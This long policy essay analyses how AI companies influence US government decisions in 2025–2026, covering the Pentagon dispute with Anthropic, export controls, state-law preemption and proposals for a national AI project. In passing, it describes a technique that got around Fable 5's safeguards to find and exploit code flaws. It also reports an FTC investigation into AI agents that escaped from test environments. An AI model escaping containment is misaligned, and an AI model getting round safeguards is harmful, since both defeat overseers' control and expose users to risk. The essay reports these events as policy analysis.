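The argument for calling this public control is that voters elected Trump, not Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Many people who want Claude kept out of surveillance would still object to a defence company deciding which lawful operations the army may carry out.

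But the department could have got that control by ending the contract. Lin agreed it was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to make that easy. It didn't need to stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Public control explains why the Pentagon changed supplier much better than it explains the Pentagon's other actions.

The favouritism explanation starts with OpenAI's gain. The company announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and its president had already given heavily to Trump's main super PAC. Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation.

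But Anthropic's competitors didn't act as if they had asked for the designation. OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic shouldn't have received it. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from TechNet and three other technology trade groups, and another from employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. Michael's friendly email is also hard to explain if the aim was to give Anthropic's work to a rival.

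The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the government was punishing a critic, though the Washington judges disagreed. This would explain the public announcements, the breadth of the bans and the continuing negotiations. It also means we can learn little about safety oversight from the case. The government showed that it could overrule a lab, but it overruled this one for insisting on a safety limit.

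### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, went to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Then things moved fast:

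- On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials, and then Treasury Secretary Bessent, that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.
- On 12 June, at about 1 p.m., officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. It didn't, and a letter from the Commerce Department that afternoon forbade it to let any foreign national use them without a licence, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.
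- On 26 June the department let a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described it as asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought the government had overreacted.

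An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because none had passed the bar Mythos set. Both sides could be right if Amazon's technique unlocked nothing unusual but a better one would have unlocked abilities that only Mythos had.

The order's legal basis was weak. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department didn't already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

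### Did rivals bring the models down?

The story looks suspicious because it began with calls from companies. According to Axios, Amazon and at least five other companies phoned senior officials before the letter went out. The other companies' names aren't public. Amazon builds its own models, so it competes with Anthropic.

Amazon had a financial reason not to sabotage Anthropic, though, since it had invested at least $13 billion in the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had scheduled the White House call to discuss something else and told Bessent that he was worried about every lab's models. Reuters' source, quoted in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026), said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. Telling officials about a security flaw is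 also what a responsible company should do.

Some officials had wanted controls before any of these calls. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier version of Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged trust, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic says it cut off a telecoms company promptly when the government asked.

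A fairer test of favouritism is how officials treated a similar product from a rival. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It released the model generally 13 days later, on 9 July, while Fable was unavailable for about 19 days. So the government held back both labs for similar periods. But Anthropic's reputation suffered far more, because it received a legal order after hundreds of millions of people had access, whereas OpenAI received a request before launch. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to agree.

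This case comes closer to public control than the Pentagon dispute. Officials had a real security concern, acted against a company worth nearly $1 trillion and restored the models after it strengthened the safeguards. But the process was poor. The letter gave no details of the threat, and officials seem to have acted on one company's report about another company's product. Anthropic has long said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a law with clear and fair procedures.

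To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to its models, technical staff to work with them and a lot of computing power. CAISI has a small budget and badly needs that help. But the promise also makes CAISI more dependent on a company it tests, so even a conflict between a lab and the government can end in closer ties between them.

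*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had refused an earlier request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to resolve the dispute. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk opposing the White House.

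### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws is a better test of the industry's power, because most of the large companies and the President wanted it.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to do the same. OpenAI had asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in March. Anthropic disagreed, and Amodei argued in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt when Congress had no plan for federal rules.

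The companies' opponents were unusually well organised. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected, as did child safety groups and musicians who wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Senator Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort, tried to save the ban by agreeing on a weaker, five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she then changed her mind. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

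The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once it was clear he had lost. A few days earlier, the vote might have been close. It was still a heavy defeat for an industry backed by the White House.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order he told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them and asked his advisers to draft a federal law. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California, New York and Illinois have kept theirs.

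The bills that followed in 2026 included the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Neither had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any unfinished bill will have to be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers.

These defeats fit Becker's theory of competing pressure groups better than Stigler's theory of the powerful few. Preemption would have taken power from state governments, which, unlike the ordinary citizens who share the risk from an untested model, have lawyers, staff and direct access to senators.

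### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under more rules than it does now. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 64% held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In spring 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Eighty percent said yes, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far.

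The Institute for Family Studies found in late 2025 that 57% of voters opposed having Congress block state AI laws and 19% were in favour. The institute is a conservative group that campaigned against this preemption, and its views may have influenced the poll's wording, but the gap is large.

Such polls are a rough guide to the public interest at best. Someone who wants "safety rules" may never have thought about whether the waiting period for a model should be 30 days or 90. The polls also don't show how much people care, and a senator can safely ignore a view that most voters hold weakly.

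### A scorecard of ten decisions

The table compares what the labs wanted with what happened. "For" and "against" refer to the measure in the first column, and "unclear" means the lab took no clear public position.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | What happened | What polls favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres, July 2025 | For | For | For | For | Unclear | Adopted in the AI Action Plan | No close match |
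| Federal support for training on copyrighted work, July 2025 | For | For, in court | For | For | Unclear | Left out of the plan | No close match |
| EU code for general-purpose models, July 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed one chapter | Adopted | No close match |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | For | Against | For | For | Unclear | Rejected | Against |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Sought exemptions | For | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Weakened, then signed | For safety rules |
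| Executive order against state laws, December 2025 | For | Wanted federal rules first | For | Unclear | Unclear | Signed, but state laws remain | Against |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, March 2026 | Against | Against | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Imposed; courts divided | No close match |
| Government review up to 90 days before release, May 2026 | For | For | Unclear | Against | Against | Cut to 30 days | For government tests |
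| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Unclear | Against | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Imposed, then lifted after 18 days | No close match |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | For | For | For | For | For | Signed | For government tests, which it lacks |

The theory of competing interests predicts that labs have the most influence when they agree. In four of the ten decisions, at least two labs took a position and none disagreed. The labs got what they wanted on data centres and the accord, but not on copyright or the Pentagon's designation. If each result were a coin toss, they would win at least two of four about 69% of the time, so this record is no evidence for the prediction. Ten decisions are also far too few to refute it.

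Both victories were on matters where Trump already agreed with the labs, so even these may owe little to the labs' unity.

Cases where labs want opposite things are harder to score, because one of them usually wins. Meta and xAI got much of what they wanted on the length of the review, and OpenAI and Anthropic lost. That shows some companies had influence, but a count of whether "the industry" won wouldn't capture it.

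In this small group of decisions, who opposed the labs is a better predictor of the outcome. The labs lost on copyright, where record companies and publishers opposed them, on preemption, where the states did, and on the Pentagon's designation, where the President did. They did best against scattered citizens or campaigners with little power. But this pattern was found after the results were known, so it needs testing on new decisions. A vote in the next Congress on compulsory testing would be a useful test if the labs were split and no powerful industry opposed them.

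Policy followed the polls most clearly when the Senate voted in public on state laws. When Trump acted alone, on the December order and the accord, he chose less strict policies than most people wanted. Two or three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a recorded vote makes it easier for voters to punish a senator.

### How the choice of cases could mislead

These decisions are on the scorecard because journalists wrote about them, and journalists mostly write about open disputes. They rarely report that an agency quietly accepted a company's definition of a dangerous model, or that a senator decided not to introduce a bill. If companies usually win such quiet decisions, the scorecard understates their influence.

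Judging the labs' influence by public decisions alone could produce a large error. Suppose the government makes 50 decisions that matter to the labs, 10 of them in public. If the labs win 3 of the 10 public decisions and 36 of the other 40, they win 78% overall, but anyone who counts only the public decisions will get 30%.

A critic who starts with a list of suspicious policies makes the opposite mistake by leaving out policies that companies disliked. The scorecard also gives a vote that affected every state the same weight as a dispute over one company's contracts. Some of its cases aren't independent, because the December order was a second attempt at what the Senate had rejected in July. A lab's public position may also differ from what it wants, since a company can safely praise a strict bill that it expects to fail.

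Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing which decisions to study before they know the results. They could take every frontier AI bill that gets a committee hearing in 2027, record what each lab asked for and what the public favours in polls, and then see what happens to the bill. Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying used much the same method. This would still miss quiet decisions inside agencies unless officials published their contacts with companies.

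### Other explanations for friendly policies

Even when a lab gets what it asked for, it may not have caused the decision. At least three other explanations fit much of the record.

Officials may already have agreed with the companies. Trump has opposed regulation throughout his political career, and he repealed Biden's AI order before most of the lobbying of his second term had begun. The best way to distinguish agreement from influence is to find a company that changes its position and see whether officials change theirs too.

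OpenAI's change of position offers a partial test of its influence on Trump. Between March 2025 and June 2026, the company went from wanting a voluntary partnership with the government to wanting compulsory tests. Trump didn't follow, and three months later he signed the accord instead. That suggests he was also acting on his own views in 2025, or listening to other companies. Emails showing that officials had planned to keep testing compulsory until a lab objected would be evidence against this.

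However, officials' prior agreement with the companies doesn't fully rule out industry influence. Musk spent heavily to elect Trump, and some investors became officials. Companies that help choose officials may not need to persuade them afterwards.

Officials may also regulate lightly because they fear losing to China. If that were their main reason, they should also support measures that hold China back even when those measures hurt American companies. The administration's record is mixed. The June export controls hurt Anthropic badly, and officials justified them partly by the danger of hostile foreign users. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had lobbied for the sale, and many supporters of a tough line on China opposed it. If officials raise the threat from China only when this favors American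 companies, influence becomes the more likely explanation.

Finally, Congress may simply be deadlocked, as it is on most divisive subjects. In that case, bills the labs want should fail too, as preemption did twice in 2025. If the labs had captured Congress, their bills should pass while the bills they oppose die. To test which explanation fits better, researchers could compare AI safety bills with bills on other subjects that had similar numbers of sponsors and support in polls. If the AI bills died more often, and especially if committee chairs dropped them soon after meeting a lab's lobbyists, deadlock alone would not explain the difference.

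## Whether the influence would carry over to a national AI project, and what could limit it

In 2026 the government punished one lab, held back two labs' models and let the companies write their own safety accord. Some people think it should go further and take charge of developing advanced AI, with the labs working for the government. Whether that would serve the public depends on how much of their influence the labs would keep.

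### The case for a state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Washington would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He thought the labs might become something like defence contractors, while a few hundred of their best researchers moved to a secure site. He didn't expect the state to seize the companies. He thought that no start-up could protect such a technology from Chinese spies, and that a private chief executive shouldn't control something that could decide a war, when a government at least has a chain of command, courts and elections.

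In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI its main recommendation. It proposed that the government offer multiyear contracts to leading AI and data-centre companies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government.

The argument that such a project would serve the public has several steps:

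1. Private labs work for their owners and customers, whose interests sometimes conflict with the public's.
2. In a national project, an elected government would choose the goals.
3. Officials would form those goals independently of the labs.
4. Officials could tell whether the labs were pursuing them.
5. Officials could correct or replace a lab that wasn't.
6. A national project would therefore serve the public better than private labs do.

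Few people deny that owners' interests can conflict with the public's, or that the government would formally be in charge of a national AI project. The disagreement is about whether officials would be independent, well informed and able to enforce their decisions. If the labs supplied the project's staff, information and rules, officials could direct it in good faith and still be pursuing the labs' goals.

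The government has some goals of its own, such as Trump's wish to keep America's lead in AI. But no one can work out from the goal of staying ahead of China how long to test a model before starting to train the next one. Someone has to turn a broad goal into hundreds of technical decisions, and lab staff would be the obvious people to ask. They could therefore decide most of what the project did without changing the President's goal.

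Even so, a project that the labs partly steered might be better than no project. Suppose the public would want 20% of computing power to go to safety research, and labs left alone would spend 5%. If the labs' influence lowered a national project's share from 20% to 12.5%, the public would still be better off than without the project. It would be worse off if the project also freed the labs from the rivals, journalists and state governments that restrain them now, and the share fell below 5%.

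### The case against

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson lean towards several projects rather than one because a single project would concentrate power, though they think the answer is very unclear. Competing labs have the skill and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, and a merger would remove that check. The President and his staff can deal closely with only a few companies, so the fewer projects there are, the closer each is likely to get to the government.

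Hadshar and Davidson consider rules that would stop the project from making money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying. They doubt that such rules would last, because a government could drop its own rules whenever they became inconvenient, whereas a lab with rivals has to keep its customers to survive. In a variation, the project would do only the first and most expensive stage of training, and private companies would adapt and sell the models. The project would then have no profits to spend on lobbying, though the companies selling its models would.

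Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AGI might lead to a world government, governments, not companies, should lead the first AGI project, with several democracies sharing control under a temporary arrangement. Sharing control would also help limit the labs' influence, because a British or Japanese official would have no reason to protect an American lab that had won over the White House. However, all the partners might still rely on the same lab for information.

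In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose an AI Manhattan Project for a different reason, arguing that China would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. Schmidt used to run Google and invests in AI, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. Aschenbrenner also runs an investment fund focused on AI, so people with money in the industry have taken both sides.

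The political scientist Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. An important difference for oversight is that the Manhattan Project had a goal anyone could check. A contractor couldn't pass off failure as success, because everyone would see whether the bomb exploded. In a national AI project, officials could easily measure whether the models were getting more capable, but would find it much harder to measure whether they were safe. That would give the labs more room to influence the verdict on safety.

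### How each channel would change

| Channel | Likely change in a national project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Stronger | The labs would share one large budget to defend, with fewer rivals to argue against them |
| Election money | Weaker from companies, about the same from executives and investors | Federal contractors may not give to federal campaigns, but the people who run and own them may |
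| Revolving door | Stronger | Officials and lab staff would work together, and few outsiders would have security clearances |
| Policy texts | Stronger | Hardly anyone outside the project would see a draft |
| Information | Could go either way | Officials could demand every test result but might need the labs to interpret it |
| Agenda-setting | Stronger | Officials who had promised to build AI quickly would tend to see a delay as a failure |

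Secrecy would be the biggest obstacle to limiting the companies' influence over a national project. The labs lost the fight over state laws in 2025 because governors, musicians and child safety groups could read the proposed clause and object to it. They could not organise against a classified rule on testing. Some secrecy would be necessary to protect the models from theft, but officials could also use it to hide embarrassing results.

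Governments also tend to regulate their own projects leniently. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, found that publicly owned facilities broke American clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. An official who ran a national AI project and also judged its safety would have the same conflict.

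Requiring security clearances would leave fewer people able to contradict the labs. Non-citizens generally can't get a clearance, and many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. A university scientist might wait months for clearance to look at a single test, while a lab's own staff would already have it. Contractors also value people with clearances. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, found that in 2019 the 14 largest defence contractors employed more than 1,700 people who had recently been senior or purchasing officials at the Defense Department.

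Depending on fewer suppliers would make it harder for the government to punish one. Suppose a lab cuts corners on safety in a way that officials expect to cost the public $2 billion. If other labs are ready to take over and switching costs $500 million, officials should switch. If no other lab is ready and switching would cause a year's delay, whose harm officials put at $10 billion, they will probably put up with the problem. In 2026 the Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic partly because OpenAI was willing to take its place.

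Paying for the project could give the government bargaining power over the labs. In *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (2020), Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan found that the Pentagon awarded more contracts without competition after American defence companies merged, but they found no evidence that large weapons cost significantly more as a result. They inferred that the government had kept prices down because it was often the only buyer. The labs have more than a billion other users, so the government would have less bargaining power over them unless the project took up most of their computing capacity or the law stopped them from selling elsewhere.

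A national project would help officials most by getting them more information. A contract could require the lab to hand over records of its training and of every failed test, along with a copy of the model, and officials could refuse to pay if it didn't. That would be a large improvement on the voluntary review.

Understanding the records would still take people who know how the models work. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, raises the problem of tacit knowledge, meaning skills that staff have never written down. Even if the government took over a lab's building, it couldn't make the researchers think hard. Such knowledge can also help the government a great deal. When the chemical company DuPont built the first large plutonium reactor for the Manhattan Project, its engineers left room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for. The reactor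 stalled in September 1944, and the extra fuel got it going again.

The Super Intelligence Force is an early test of who would set the agenda. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It will ask the President's science advisers for a report on the risks. If those advisers are the council that Sacks co-chairs, people with large AI investments or jobs at AI companies would write most of the report.

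The Force has also told labs to report hacks and other incidents quickly, and Emil Michael is building a system to collect the reports. But the Force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its meeting. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance had praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Stan reported that Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic at the Federal Trade Commission over AI agents that escaped from test environments. He therefore has to work with two companies that his agency may soon penalise.

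### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a national AI project so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department and other agencies to speed up scientific research with AI and to share government data with universities and companies. The mission mostly applies AI to science and doesn't try to build a frontier model, so it can show how the government works with the labs but not how it would govern them.

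The mission's first official meeting took place on 18 December 2025. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 companies met Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Michael Kratsios and Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, and signed memorandums of understanding. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Meta. IBM, where Gil used to run research, also signed.

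The signatories had either replied to a request for information from the Department of Energy or already had projects with it, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). So the partners were largely companies that had put themselves forward. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* also invited ideas about what AI could do for national security. This is a sensible way to find out what is possible, but companies that answer are likely to suggest problems their own products can solve.

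There is little sign that the labs chose the mission's goals. Trump signed the order weeks before the meeting, and the work covers subjects such as nuclear energy and quantum computing, which the department has studied for decades. The companies may have helped shape the order in private, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

The AI companies' role as suppliers is much clearer. Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories early access to some of its tools, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. Anthropic offered a dedicated team of engineers, according to *US Energy Department signs AI collaboration deals with Big Tech*. In October 2026, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD contributed $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium,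 according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (2026).

That is nearly half of the $5 billion that Washenko (2026) reported for the whole mission in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. The comparison probably overstates what the companies gave up, because a credit worth $1 at list price costs a cloud company less than $1 to provide. But even a gift that costs the giver little can create dependence. Suppose a laboratory spends two years building its software around one company's free tools, and rewriting it for another company's tools would cost $5 million. When the credits run out, the first company can charge up to $5 million more than its rivals before the laboratory would save money by leaving.

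The department has tried to prevent this. According to insideHPC, anything the mission produces has to be "architecture-agnostic", which should mean that it doesn't depend on one company's hardware or design. Officials could test this by moving a few projects to a different supplier each year and publishing the cost.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Genesis Mission had 297 projects by October 2026. The mission had also started a fellowship that trains graduate students both at national laboratories and with industry partners, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). The fellows could become experts the government badly needs, and many of them will know the companies well before they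 take their first public job.

According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research to Genesis. If the reports were right, the labs' influence over science would be growing without any lobbying, because researchers who wanted money would have to propose work that used AI.

### Government stakes in the labs

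The government could also own part of a lab. Trump said in June 2026 that it might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly been discussing the idea with the White House for more than a year. OpenAI proposed donating 1% to 5% of its shares to a public fund that would share the returns with citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Anthropic had held no such talks by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the White House has announced a deal.

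Others wanted the government to take more. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. Sacks called it a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argued that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of profits. (This Sanders is Nathan, a data scientist.)

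Many in the industry fear public ownership. Fortune reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had spent six months warning other technology leaders that the government would nationalise them. The labs would therefore not necessarily welcome a national project. They have eagerly sought government contracts, data and electricity, which they can get without giving up control. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks that nationalisation usually begins with small steps such as public stakes in companies, subsidies and dependence on government purchases. Those steps can also give a company more influence over the government, since officials won't want a business they have paid for to fail.

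*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) points out that a stake creates a conflict for the regulator, because the government's shares may lose value if officials delay a dangerous model. But the government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits. If a delay cost a profitable lab $1 billion in taxable profit, the Treasury would lose $210 million in tax, and a 5% stake would add about $40 million to the government's loss (5% of the remaining $790 million). The stake would therefore increase the government's financial interest in leniency by less than a fifth.

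Favouritism between labs is a bigger worry. The Treasury taxes every lab at the same rate, so its revenue doesn't depend on which one wins a customer. If the government owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, it would gain a little whenever officials were stricter with Anthropic. A stake of the same size in every existing lab would avoid that, but the government would still have a reason to favour those labs over newcomers.

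A stake also doesn't have to give the US government any control. In August 2025 the government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. On those terms, officials would learn nothing new about a lab's models by owning part of the lab.

### Weakening the rewards a lab can offer

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for AI research, stronger ethics rules and better access for civil society. Nobody has tested these reforms on frontier AI, but governments have tried many similar ones elsewhere.

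Longer cooling-off periods would make a future job less useful as a reward. Marc Law and Cheryl Long found in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (2012) that American utility regulators in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to take private jobs after leaving office. They also had less expertise and served shorter terms, so the laws probably discouraged some good candidates.

The cost would be much higher in AI. If a tester could earn $1 million a year at a lab and $200,000 elsewhere, a two-year ban on working for any lab would cost that person $1.6 million. Few people with that choice would take the government job. The government could instead bar testers only from labs whose models they had tested, or pay them during the ban. Neither option would help much in a national project where every tester had worked on every lab's models.

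A recusal rule without waivers would keep officials from deciding matters in which they have a financial interest of their own. Sacks, for example, would have had to sell far more of his investments or stay out of AI policy. But officials can break even a strict rule. American judges can't hear a case if they own shares in one of the parties, and the parties can't waive that rule. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal found that 131 federal judges had broken it in 685 cases since 2010. Many said they hadn't noticed. Congress responded to the violations by requiring judges to publish their holdings online.

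It is also uncertain how many decisions recusal would change. A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration on medicines. Financial conflicts were common and members rarely stepped aside, yet excluding everyone with a conflict wouldn't have reversed the outcome of any vote. The case for strict recusal is stronger for a White House adviser, who, unlike a conflicted committee member, has no colleagues who can outvote them.

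### Letting outsiders see what happened

Publishing officials' contacts and drafts would make influence easier to detect and give opponents a chance to answer, but it might not make access more equal. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators published lists of their meetings on the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading. Kimberly Krawiec used the lists in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) to show that the financial industry had far more meetings than public interest groups did, an imbalance that continued even though the lists were public.

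Publication can also change what officials say. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to release transcripts of the meetings at which it sets interest rates. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after that decision. They found that members prepared more thoroughly afterwards but became more reluctant to disagree, and concluded that the better preparation probably mattered more.

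Publication is probably the easiest reform for AI. The White House could have released its unclassified testing framework, with a one-page list of who commented on it, with little effort. In a secret project, the public couldn't see everything, but members of Congress with clearances could see each draft with the labs' edits marked. Some conversations would move to private phone calls, as they do now.

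### Paying for independent judgement

Higher pay for government evaluators would attract people who could argue with the labs on equal terms. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, describes a recruitment drive in which the Mexican government advertised public jobs at salaries that varied randomly by place. Higher salaries attracted more able applicants, who were no less motivated by public service.

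But higher pay alone doesn't make officials honest. Ghana doubled its police officers' pay in 2010, and Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang found that officers on the main roads then tried harder to get bribes from lorry drivers and collected more. Raising pay works better when someone checks officials' work and dishonest officials might lose their jobs.

Who pays the evaluator also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors regularly reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were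 about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

This is the best evidence for any of these reforms, because it came from an experiment and the reform changed what the companies did. It is also directly relevant to the White House Accord, which lets each lab choose its outside auditor. Smoke measurements are much easier to recheck than judgements about AI models, so rechecking would catch fewer dishonest reports on AI. But assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would work the same way, even inside a secret project, if enough auditors had security clearances.

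Employing forty evaluators at $1 million each per year would cost $40 million annually, which is four times CAISI's present budget but less than 1% of the $5 billion for Genesis.

### Adding someone who can object

A second overseer answering to Congress would make it harder for a lab to silence everyone who knew about a bad result. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied a similar arrangement, in which federal and state officials take turns examining certain American banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, so they noticed problems that the states had missed or excused. But part of that benefit disappeared when the state examiners returned and reversed some of the cuts.

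A secret project could have an overseer modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to watch over the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The board's staff have clearances and can inspect the sites. It can't order changes, but the energy secretary has to publicly accept or reject its recommendations. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to some information, and Congress passed a law to restore it. An overseer like this needs Congress to defend it, and Congress may not always do so. In 1995 it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science, to save about $22 million a year.

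Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The record of such bodies is mixed. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of the American chemical industry's safety programme, which had no real penalties at the time, were improving their environmental record more slowly than companies outside it. The nuclear industry's own inspection body, founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, has a better reputation. It can share its findings with a government regulator that can close a plant, and its ratings affect what members pay for insurance. AI companies would face no comparable threat unless Congress created one.

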